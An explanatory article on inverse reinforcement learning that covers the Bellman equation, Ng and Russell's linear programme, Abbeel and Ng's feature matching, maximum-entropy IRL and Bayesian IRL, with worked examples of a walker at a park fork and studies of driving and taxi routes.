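# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring goals from observed behaviour

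## What it means to infer a goal rather than copy an action

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent, which can be a person, an animal or a machine, wants by watching what it does. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. Robotics researchers use IRL to train machines from human demonstrations, and economists use a closely related method to predict how people would respond to changes such as a new tax. The main alternative, which is simpler, is to copy the behaviour without inferring a reward.

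Suppose a walker comes to a fork in a park every morning. A café lies straight ahead across a lawn, and the path to the left also leads there but is two steps longer. The walker usually turns left but occasionally cuts across the grass. An observer who copies the action learns to turn left at the fork, while one who infers the goal concludes that the walker wants to reach the café and dislikes crossing grass.

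Both lessons predict tomorrow's walk equally well, and their predictions differ only when something changes. If the café moves to the far side of the park, "turn left here" still predicts a left turn, whereas the observer who inferred a goal expects the walker to head for the new address and go round any lawn on the way. That expectation could be wrong, since the walker may turn left out of habit, or to pass a friend's window, and not mind grass at all. The copier claims less about the walker and so has fewer ways to be mistaken about them.

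Psychologists who study social learning use the term "emulation" for something between copying an action and inferring a goal. In emulation, the observer reproduces the result by their own means. Having seen the walker come out with a coffee, they go straight over the lawn to get one. *Learner-driven innovation in the stone tool technology of early Homo sapiens* describes the contrast as copying a product rather than a process. *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* adopts a distinction between goal emulation, where the observer attributes a goal to the demonstrator, and result emulation, where the observer need not do so. Most of what the cockatoos did was compatible with result emulation.

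In IRL, a reward function has to capture how the walker weighs things along the way as well as the end state. The walker's dislike of grass only becomes apparent when someone asks why they would walk two steps further than necessary. A learner can also infer a goal without adopting it. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) lists an application in which the learner worked out the preferences of guards on a perimeter patrol in order to get past them.

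The word "imitation" can be confusing here because it has more than one meaning. In *Social learning in humans and other animals*, an imitator adopts both the goal and the sequence of actions. In machine learning, "imitation learning" covers any method that learns a task from demonstrations, including IRL. Copying is narrower than either, since it reproduces an action without inferring the reason for it.

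### States, actions and rewards

Most work on IRL describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each moment the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and that action. The state therefore has to include anything that matters to the choice.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | At the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | State | The situation the agent is in | Where the walker stands |
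| a | Action | Something the agent can do in that state | Turn left, or go straight on over the lawn |
| P | Transition rules | The probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next | A step along the path brings the walker one step nearer the café |
| R | Reward | The number attached to a state, or to an action in a state | High for reaching the café, a little below zero for each step, lower still on grass |
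| γ | Discount | A number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards | How much less a coffee in ten minutes is worth than a coffee now |
| π | Policy | The probability of each action in each state | Left on most mornings |
| Q | Action value | The total discounted reward to expect after taking an action in a state | How good turning left is, with the coffee at the end of it included |
| β | Inverse temperature | How reliably the agent picks the action with the highest Q | How rarely the walker strays onto the lawn |

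The difference between R and Q matters a great deal for what follows. Turning left earns the walker nothing in itself. It is a step like any other, and the walker takes it because of where it leads. For an agent that always acts as well as possible, the two are linked by an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in each. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best the agent can do afterwards, averaged over the states the action might lead to. An observer sees only the agent's choices, which depend on Q. To recover R, the observer has to separate the immediate reward from the value of what comes later, which takes some knowledge of P and γ that copying the agent's actions doesn't require.

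The inverse temperature β allows for inconsistency. Under noisy rationality, a common assumption, better actions are exponentially more likely but never certain:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum covers every action a′ available to the agent in state s. At β = 0, the walker picks a route at random, and as β grows, the probability of the best route approaches 1. Given β, an observer can estimate how strongly the walker dislikes grass from how often the walker crosses it.

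Two different explanations lead to choice probabilities of this form. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust (2026) set out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the walker always takes the best route but knows things the observer doesn't, such as that they are late for work or that the grass is dry that morning. In Bayesian IRL, which assigns probabilities to candidate rewards, the mornings when the walker crosses the lawn count as mistakes. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the walker, because it makes sense to prevent a mistake but not to interfere with a sensible exception.

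Notation varies between fields. Rawat and Rust use β for the discount and σ for the scale of the noise, so 1/σ serves as the inverse temperature. Arora and Doshi write T for the transition rules. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write x for the state and u for the action, as control engineers do.

### From reward to behaviour and back

In the forward problem, the reward is given and the task is to find the behaviour that maximises it. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error. Chess suits it well because the reward is obvious: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

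Most tasks have no built-in score. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to the traffic's and −1 for one that does the opposite. That reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to go back and tune it.

In the inverse problem, the observer has a set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) and looks for the reward that best explains them. In the classical version, the observer also knows the transition rules. The most direct procedure is to guess a reward, solve the forward problem for it, compare the resulting behaviour with the record, adjust the guess and repeat. Solving one inverse problem this way therefore requires solving many forward problems, and the computation required grows quickly with the number of states.

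The comparison requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward relates to their behaviour. Classical IRL assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, and noisy rationality relaxes this. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because without one the morning walk would be equally good evidence that the person hates coffee but is very bad at avoiding it.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy π to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, typically by choosing the π that makes the recorded actions most probable. This is ordinary supervised learning, with states as inputs and actions as labels. It uses no reward R and doesn't assume that the demonstrator was good at the task.

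*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an early experiment in cloning pilots' behaviour in a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times: take off, climb to 2,000 feet, fly out, turn round, line up with the runway and land. The simulator logged about 90,000 events, each pairing a control action with the state of the aircraft shortly before it, to allow for the pilot's reaction time. A program then searched each pilot's logs separately for rules that predicted the control settings, and these rules make up the clone. One take-off rule amounts to pulling back hard on the stick once the plane is moving, until the nose is 4 degrees above the horizon, then levelling off.

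The resulting autopilots flew the whole route very smoothly, apparently because the program had pruned the pilots' one-off mistakes. Bain and Sammut remark that such controllers "have no representation of goals", and they could fail entirely in situations outside the training data. The autopilots could do without goals partly because the researchers had already built them into the task. They had divided the flight into seven stages, each with its own target, and had written code by hand to decide when to move from one stage to the next.

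### Where the idea comes from

Economists were inferring goals from choices long before machine learning researchers took up the problem. They call the general idea revealed preference, meaning that what people choose, given the alternatives, is evidence of what they value. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden turned this into a statistical model of one-off choices. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, extended it to decisions made over time.

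Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher could keep each bus's old engine running or replace it for about $8,000. Waiting risked a breakdown, which meant a towing bill and annoyed passengers, and the company had no record of what that annoyance cost. From ten years of monthly records on 104 buses, Rust estimated the costs that would make Zurcher's pattern of replacements the best possible one. Maintenance researchers usually started from the costs and derived the best schedule, but Rust explained in a footnote, "I go backwards and infer the objective function."

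In that study, Rust treated Zurcher's optimality as a hypothesis to test against the data, whereas much of the later work on IRL takes it for granted. Rust could not tell how much of the total came from routine maintenance and how much from lost goodwill, because Zurcher's choices depended on the sum and the data did not include breakdowns or actual running costs.

Rust's study belongs to structural econometrics, which dates back to work in the 1940s at the Cowles Foundation, an economics research institute. The competing approach, reduced-form econometrics, summarises behaviour without inferring preferences. Rawat and Rust compare the split between the two to the one between IRL and copying. Their example is the Danish tax on new cars, which had been among the highest in the world for so long, and had varied so little, that past behaviour gave hardly any direct evidence of what a cut would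 do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish car owners want and simulated their response. In the simulation, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. These are predictions, not observed results, but a summary of past behaviour could hardly have produced them.

In machine learning, the idea goes back to Stuart Russell's conference abstract *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), which proposed inferring rewards from behaviour. By Arora and Doshi's account, Russell saw this as a way to model human and animal behaviour, and argued that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal and offered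 three algorithms for choosing among them.

Ng and Russell wanted both to explain how people and animals behave and to build agents that can do a task well. These aims set different standards of success. A biologist studying a bee's goals needs the bee's actual reward, or something very close to it, while an engineer can use any reward that produces good driving. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) makes this distinction explicit. Its algorithm may never recover the expert's unknown reward, but it finds a policy that scores nearly as well as the expert under that reward. Much of the disagreement over whether IRL "works" comes from judging it by different standards.

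### Four views of what to learn from behaviour

Some argue that a learner should infer the goal, because a reward describes behaviour compactly and stays useful when circumstances change. Others prefer to copy the behaviour without inferring motives. Behavioural cloning trains machines this way, and memetics, the study of culture as information that people pass on by imitation, accounts for much of human life in the same way. A third view is that a machine should infer the goal but stay uncertain about it, keeping several candidate rewards and treating whatever the person does next, including corrections, as further evidence. Sceptics doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a goal. If an observer assumes only that the walker acts optimally, then seeing the walker turn left at the fork every morning can't rule out a reward R that is zero everywhere, because every action is optimal under that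 reward.

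## The case for inferring goals

Proponents of IRL accept that many rewards can explain the same behaviour, but they still want to find one because they think a reward is more useful than a policy. According to Abbeel and Ng, the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

In one of Abbeel and Ng's test problems, the reward is much more succinct than the policy. An agent moves around a grid of 128 by 128 squares, so a policy has to specify an action for each of 16,384 squares. To define the reward, they split the grid into 64 blocks, gave each block a single number and set about nine in ten of those numbers to zero. Anyone who knows the six or so nonzero numbers and the transition rules can compute the whole policy.

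Some rewards are longer. Rawat and Rust describe one with 360 million parameters, which researchers estimated from 110 million Google Maps trips. It weighs traffic and distance against things like hills and scenery. This single reward still covers every journey, whereas a policy for reaching the airport doesn't help with reaching the station. Recommendations based on the reward improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use of IRL in the real world.

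The same property lets a machine pursue a reward in situations the demonstrator never faced. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, point out that even a small change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. A learner that has the reward can work out a new policy. Parr (2024) adds in *Learning From Observing Behavior* that a robot arm can't repeat a person's movements if its joints are in different places, but it can pursue the same reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims only that a reward can transfer "in principle".

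Proponents also hope that a machine could outperform its teacher. A clone can avoid the teacher's occasional mistakes, as the flight-simulator autopilots did, but it copies the ones the teacher makes every time. A learner that knows the teacher's goal can look for a better way to achieve it. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) accurately inferred the preferences of agents that served those preferences badly, then found policies that served them significantly better. This works only if the learner can tell the teacher's mistakes from its preferences, which requires a model of how the teacher errs.

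Finally, people can read a reward function more easily than a policy. If the inferred reward function for driving gives collisions a positive weight, an engineer can spot the problem before the car moves. In a policy, the same problem might be spread across the actions for thousands of states.

### When a reward makes behaviour optimal

To infer a reward, an observer first needs to know which rewards fit the behaviour. Ng and Russell found an exact test. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a column of numbers R, one for each state. In every state, label the demonstrator's usual action a1. P_a1 is then a square table in which each row gives the probabilities of the next state when the demonstrator acts as usual, and P_a is the same table for some other action a. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

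(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0

in every row.

The derivation is short. Let V be the column of values that the demonstrator gets by acting as usual from each state onwards. Each value is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state:

V = R + γP_a1 V

Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP_a1)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column unchanged. So V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R.

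The policy is optimal if no other action has a higher action value Q in any state:

R + γP_a1 V ≥ R + γP_a V

The reward in a state does not depend on which action the demonstrator takes there, so R cancels. Dividing by γ leaves (P_a1 − P_a)V ≥ 0, and substituting the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand the middle factor, (I − γP_a1)^(-1), as I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, with one term for each step ahead. Each entry is the expected number of visits to one state by a demonstrator who starts in a given state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying this matrix by the rewards gives the value of each state. The first factor, P_a1 − P_a, is the difference between the two actions' transition probabilities. It represents the demonstrator taking action a once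 instead of the usual a1, then returning to a1.

Suppose that at the fork in the park, the walker can reach the café by going straight on over one square of lawn or by turning left along three squares of path, and that the walk ends at the café. The first factor then has a 1 for the first square of path, a −1 for the lawn and zeros elsewhere, so the condition requires being on the first square of path to be worth at least as much as being on the lawn. If γ = 0.9, the reward at the café is 20 and the reward for each square of path is −1, then being on the first square of path is worth about 11.9, and being on the lawn is worth 18 plus the reward for grass. Turning left is therefore optimal if the reward for grass is about −6.1 or lower. The walker's choice sets no lower limit on that reward, so −7 and −700 fit equally well.

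A reward of zero everywhere always passes the test, because it makes the left-hand side zero regardless of the other two factors. Every policy is optimal under this reward, so an observer could rule out R = 0 by requiring that the demonstrator's policy be the only optimal one. But as Vaidyanath notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. If a reward passes, the same reward divided by a million also passes.

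### Choosing one reward

Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding two preferences of their own. They wanted the demonstrator's action to beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and they wanted the rewards to be small. The result is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently:

maximise Σ_s min_a [(P_a1(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

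P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s, and the minimum runs over the actions other than a1, so it picks out the next-best action in each state. R must also satisfy the optimality condition, and no reward may exceed a fixed limit, R_max, in absolute value. Without that limit there would be no best R, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the margin by ten.

λ sets how heavily the programme penalises large rewards. The penalty tends to push rewards to exactly zero in most states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* shows that raising λ made the estimated reward simpler in one of Ng and Russell's examples, where only one state carries a reward. If λ exceeds a threshold, the penalty outweighs any possible gain in margin and the solution becomes R = 0. Vaidyanath therefore recommends a value just below the threshold.

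At the fork, the margin is the value of being on the path minus the value of being on the lawn. The rewards for grass and for the first square of path count in full, but the café's reward almost cancels out because both routes lead there. With λ just below its threshold, which is 1 here, the programme gives the first square of path the highest reward allowed, the lawn the lowest, and everything else, including the café, zero. A robot with this reward turns left, just as the walker does. Anyone who took the reward as a description of the walker would conclude that the walker doesn't care about coffee. The observer can't correct that mistake from the data, having never seen the walker choose between the café and somewhere else.

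If the observer has to estimate the transition rules from samples, a small error can make the worse of two nearly equal actions look better. Komanduru and Honorio therefore assume that some reward makes the demonstrator's action better than every alternative by a clear margin. Under that assumption, the number of samples that guarantees a correct answer grows a little faster than the square of the number of states, and halving the margin quadruples the number of samples.

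### Performing as well as the expert

Ng and Russell's linear programme needs a separate reward value for every state and a complete record of what the demonstrator does in each. Ng and Russell also proposed algorithms for large state spaces and for recorded trajectories. Parr considers their original method for trajectories not very practical but an important first step. Abbeel and Ng took the next step four years after Ng and Russell's work, aiming to match the expert's performance rather than find the expert's reward.

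They describe each state by a list of k features φ(s), each between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might be whether the car is in the right-hand lane and another whether it has just hit something. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The features are known and the weights w are not. The sizes of the true weights add up to at most 1.

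Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the total discounted reward that a policy π can expect. It equals w·μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(s_t)]

Abbeel and Ng call μ(π) the policy's feature expectations. This vector measures how much of each feature the agent accumulates under π, with later moments counting for less. The observer can estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over recorded trajectories, without knowing w.

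The algorithm then alternates between finding weights and finding a policy:

1. Start with a random policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, treat those weights as the true reward and use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for them.
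5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

For example, if the expert keeps to the right-hand lane more than any policy so far, the next weights will tend to favour that lane, and the next policy will use it more. When the algorithm stops, a person can test the policies and choose one, or the computer can mix them by picking one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the mixture's feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

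Being within ε in features guarantees being within ε in value. If π̃ is the mixture and w* the expert's true weights, then

|w*·μ(π̃) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The double bars denote the length of a vector. The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second step holds because the limit on the sizes of the weights means w* has length at most 1.

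The proof holds whatever w* is, because the mixture scores within ε of the expert under every permitted set of weights, including the true one. For the same reason, a successful match doesn't show which weights are true, so the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. The mixture also can't score more than ε above the expert, so outperforming the expert by more than that requires other methods.

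Abbeel and Ng also proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and that both this number and the number of demonstrations required depend on the number of features rather than the number of states. Their bound on the number of demonstrations is very conservative. For the grid problem, with 64 features and γ = 0.99, the formula requires about ten million trajectories for 95 per cent confidence of coming within 1 per cent of the largest possible total reward, but in the experiment a few were enough to approach the expert's performance.

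Copying needed far more demonstrations. One of the rival methods repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. Two others learned a single rule for each block of the grid, which was too crude to ever match the expert. These are weak versions of copying. The IRL learner could also plan using the exact transition rules, and Abbeel and Ng had built the true reward from the same features they gave the learner. The result shows how much a learner can gain from that knowledge, but a better copying method might have narrowed the gap.

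### The driving simulation

Abbeel and Ng's second experiment had no true reward. In a simulator, a car drove on a three-lane motorway at a fixed 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other traffic. It could use any lane or the verge on either side, and driving on the verge was sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. The 15 features recorded the car's position across the road and its distance from the nearest car in its lane.

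One of the researchers demonstrated five styles of driving for two minutes each. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred the right-hand lane, while the "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. In a variation on the nice style, the driver kept to the right-hand lane and swerved onto the verge to avoid cars. In a variation on the nasty style, the driver stayed on the verge and returned to the road to hit them. The fifth driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. For each style, the researchers ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and picked a policy by inspection.

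| Style | Time in collision, teacher | Time in collision, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The learner reproduced all five styles recognisably but not perfectly. For instance, the nasty teacher spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, while the learner spent only 32 per cent there. Abbeel and Ng could not report a score because they had no reward to measure the learner against.

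The weights on collisions support the claim that people can read a reward. They are negative for the two careful drivers, clearly positive for the two aggressive ones and close to zero for the driver who ignored other cars. Other weights are less informative. The nasty driver on the verge spent 71 per cent of the time there, yet the weights for the verge and the right-hand lane are almost identical, at 0.056 and 0.059, so nobody could tell from them which the driver preferred. Abbeel and Ng say the weights generally make intuitive sense, but that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

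### Doing the task and knowing what someone wants

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) treats doing a task well and learning what someone wants as separate problems, and the best answer to one may not be the best answer to the other.

When the aim is to get a task done, the reward is only a means of producing good behaviour, so the natural test is the one Arora and Doshi recommend, which compares the values of the expert's policy and the learned policy under the true reward. They advise against measuring how close the inferred reward is to the true one. Doubling every reward does not change the best behaviour, while two reward functions that differ in only a few places can lead to very different behaviour. A learner can score perfectly on their test with the wrong reward, as does the robot that turns left because its learned reward favours the first square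 of path.

That reward is a failure if the aim is to learn what someone wants. A friend who used it to decide whether to bring the walker a coffee would get the wrong answer. The economists who simulated a cut in Denmark's car tax also needed people's actual preferences, to judge whether citizens would be better off. Inferred preferences are also harder to test, because the observer doesn't have the true reward to compare them with.

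The argument from transfer makes this distinction less clear. An engineer who only wants good driving can ignore the true reward as long as conditions stay the same. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers that case, because both sets of feature expectations come from the same transition rules. If the rules change, the engineer has to plan again from the inferred weights, so it matters whether those weights are right. The best-known argument for inferring rewards therefore depends on a case that the guarantee does not cover. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that no general guarantee of robust transfer is possible when a learner infers a reward under one set of transition rules and uses it under another. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds conditions under which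 observing at least two experts, each acting under sufficiently different transition rules, is enough for the reward to transfer.

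## Estimating a reward from imperfect behaviour

Suppose an observer watches the fork in the park for 100 mornings, and the walker takes the path on 88 of them and crosses the lawn on the other 12. A walker who always picks the better route could produce this record only if the two routes were exactly equal in value. An observer who assumes the walker is optimal would therefore have to conclude that they are equal, and would conclude the same if the walker had taken the path on 12 mornings and the lawn on 88.

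Rawat and Rust point out that an optimal policy picks a single action in each state unless several tie for best, but in real data people do different things in what looks like the same state. A model that assumes exactly optimal behaviour therefore gives such data zero probability under every reward except those that make the conflicting actions tie.

The methods of Ng, Russell and Abbeel don't resolve this. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that looking for a large margin fails when no reward makes the demonstrations clearly better than every alternative. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching can handle imperfect demonstrations, but only by mixing several policies. Many mixtures match the demonstrations equally well, and the method has no rule for choosing among them.

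### How much the walker dislikes grass

Under noisy rationality, π(a | s) is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). With two actions, dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

log(π(path) / π(lawn)) = β(Q(path) − Q(lawn))

The left-hand side comes straight from the record. It is log(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. For the right-hand side, let each step cost 1 and let c be the additional cost of crossing the grass, measured in steps. The path takes three steps and the lawn takes one, and the coffee at the end is the same either way. Ignoring discounting, the path is therefore better by c − 2, and

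β(c − 2) = 2, so c = 2 + 2/β

The record gives a different answer for each value of β:

| Assumed β | Inferred dislike of grass, c | Predicted share taking a path five steps longer than the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 steps | 62% |
| 1 | 4 steps | 27% |
| 2 | 3 steps | 2% |

All three rows fit the 100 mornings equally well. An observer who thinks the walker is careless (a low β) infers a strong dislike of crossing the lawn from the 88 per cent, since even a careless person usually chose the path. An observer who thinks the walker is careful infers from the 12 crossings that the routes are close in value. The inferred goal therefore depends on the assumed level of noise, and so do predictions. If gardeners rerouted the path so that it was five steps longer than the lawn, the observer who assumed a low β would expect the walker to take the path most mornings, while those who assumed a higher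 β would expect the walker to cross the grass most mornings.

Observing more mornings at the same fork doesn't help. With β = 1, 100 mornings are already enough to place c between about 3.4 and 4.6 with 95 per cent confidence, a range narrower than the gap between 4 and 6. A second fork with a longer detour would help, because the two forks together give two equations for the two unknowns. This works only if the walker is equally inconsistent at both forks. It also assumes that the errors are random. A walker who always underestimates the length of the path errs systematically, and no value of β describes that.

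### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many distributions of behaviour can match the demonstrator's features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, because it adds no other preference between paths. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a second justification, from game theory. If an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the highest-entropy distribution minimises the expected loss from assigning low probability to what happens.

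When every action has a certain outcome, the maximum-entropy distribution gives a path ζ the probability

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

Here f_ζ is the sum of the features along the path, θ holds one weight per feature, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability increases exponentially with its reward. The inverse temperature β doesn't appear because the weights absorb it. The weights are derived as Lagrange multipliers, which measure how strongly each feature constraint binds, but they behave exactly like a reward, so matching features also produces a reward.

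To find the weights, the learner maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The logarithm of P(ζ) is θ·f_ζ − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of the features under the model. The gradient is therefore

demonstrated feature counts − predicted feature counts

At the fork, a learner with β = 1 that starts from c = 3 predicts grass on 27 per cent of mornings, but the walker crosses on only 12 per cent. Because the walker crosses less often than predicted, the learner lowers the reward for grass until the prediction matches the record, at c = 4. When each action has a certain outcome, this kind of hill-climbing can't get stuck on a lower peak, because there is only one peak.

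The predicted counts are the expensive part, since the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing paths by working backwards from the destination. In its general form, this backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is that V is a smoothed maximum of the action values. With β = 1 and c = 4, and leaving out the coffee, the path is worth −3 and the lawn −5. The ordinary value at the fork is −3, while the soft value is log(e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or about −2.87. The soft value is slightly higher because it also counts the lawn, even though the lawn is the worse route.

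The Q values give the probability of each action. Beginning at the starting point, a forward pass uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state. The learner repeats both passes each time it adjusts the weights.

When actions have uncertain outcomes, the 2008 version only approximates the distribution. Gleave and Toyer show that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories would also reward an agent for randomness in the world, which favours risky actions. Ziebart's 2010 version uses causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

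### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, each treated as a state. They described routes by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left and right turns, and assumed that the drivers' preferences were the same for every destination. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403, given where each trip began and ended.

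| Method | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Same, using its cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model did best, by a modest but statistically significant margin. The fastest-route rule, which wasn't fitted to the drivers' behaviour, still got 72 per cent of the distance right. Rawat and Rust say the model correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of paths, but that figure is the share of distance. Only about half the predicted routes matched the drivers' routes almost entirely. The test also measures prediction on a fixed network, so it can't show whether the weights are the drivers' real preferences.

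The "noisy choice at each junction" model also uses exp(Q), but it calculates Q as if the driver will take the best route from the next junction onwards. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. One splits off at A, while the other two share a road at first and divide later. At A, the separate route and the shared road have the same Q, so the junction model gives each a probability of 50 per cent. The two routes along the shared road then get 25 per cent each, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives every route a third.

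Ziebart and colleagues regard the uneven split as a defect because they think equally good plans should be equally likely. But if the two later routes differ by a single side street, most drivers would think of them as one route, and 50–25–25 would be closer to the truth than an even split. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews several corrections that transport researchers have developed for overlapping routes.

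### A distribution over rewards

The junction model comes from Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced a year before the taxi study. They argue that the evidence is usually too thin to support a single answer. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a state from which chance may take it to any of three places, and it could be doing so for the sake of any one of them. They therefore update the probability of every candidate reward by Bayes' rule:

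P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(record | R)

The prior P(R) is what the observer believed about the reward before seeing the record. The likelihood P(record | R) is the product of the noisy-rational probabilities of the recorded actions. Ramachandran and Amir write α for the inverse temperature and interpret it as the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well.

Take four candidates for the walker's dislike of grass, equally probable at first, with β = 1. After the observer sees the walker take the path once, the probabilities become:

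| Dislike of grass, c | Before | Chance of taking the path | After one morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 25% | 12% | 5% |
| 2 steps | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| 4 steps | 25% | 88% | 35% |
| 6 steps | 25% | 98% | 40% |

Observing one morning makes indifference to grass unlikely but barely helps distinguish c = 4 from c = 6. After 88 mornings on the path and 12 on the lawn, c = 4 is about 500,000 times as probable as c = 6, and it is more probable than the other two values by a far larger factor.

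That confidence depends on assuming β = 1. Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge in a footnote that α should be uncertain too, but they fix it for simplicity. If the observer also allows β = 0.5, then β = 0.5 and c = 6 fit the record exactly as well as β = 1 and c = 4. Observing more mornings at that fork would not change the relative probability of those two explanations from its prior value. A Bayesian method can represent this doubt only if the observer includes it in the model.

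The prior can also encode knowledge about the rewards. If most states don't matter, a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, is suitable. For problems where a few states are goals and the rest are worth little, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior with peaks at both extremes of the reward range. They also prove that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. The algorithm's preference for small rewards, which breaks ties between candidate rewards, is therefore also an assumption that most rewards are close to zero.

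Nobody can compute the updated probabilities directly for more than a few states, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward and repeatedly proposes a small change to it. It always accepts a change to a more probable reward and sometimes accepts one to a less probable reward, so that it visits each reward in proportion to its probability. Each step needs the optimal policy for the proposed reward. A small change to the reward usually changes that policy little or not at all, so the algorithm can update the old policy with little computation.

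The average of the samples is the best estimate of the reward for minimising squared error. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner that has to act minimises its expected loss by planning for the same average. Their experiments used random worlds with 10 to 1,000 states and two deliberately imperfect demonstrators, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL came substantially closer than Ng and Russell's algorithm to both the true rewards and the best achievable performance. Its main drawback is that it is hard to scale. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple settings, while descendants of maximum-entropy IRL could already control simulated robots.

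### Adversarial methods

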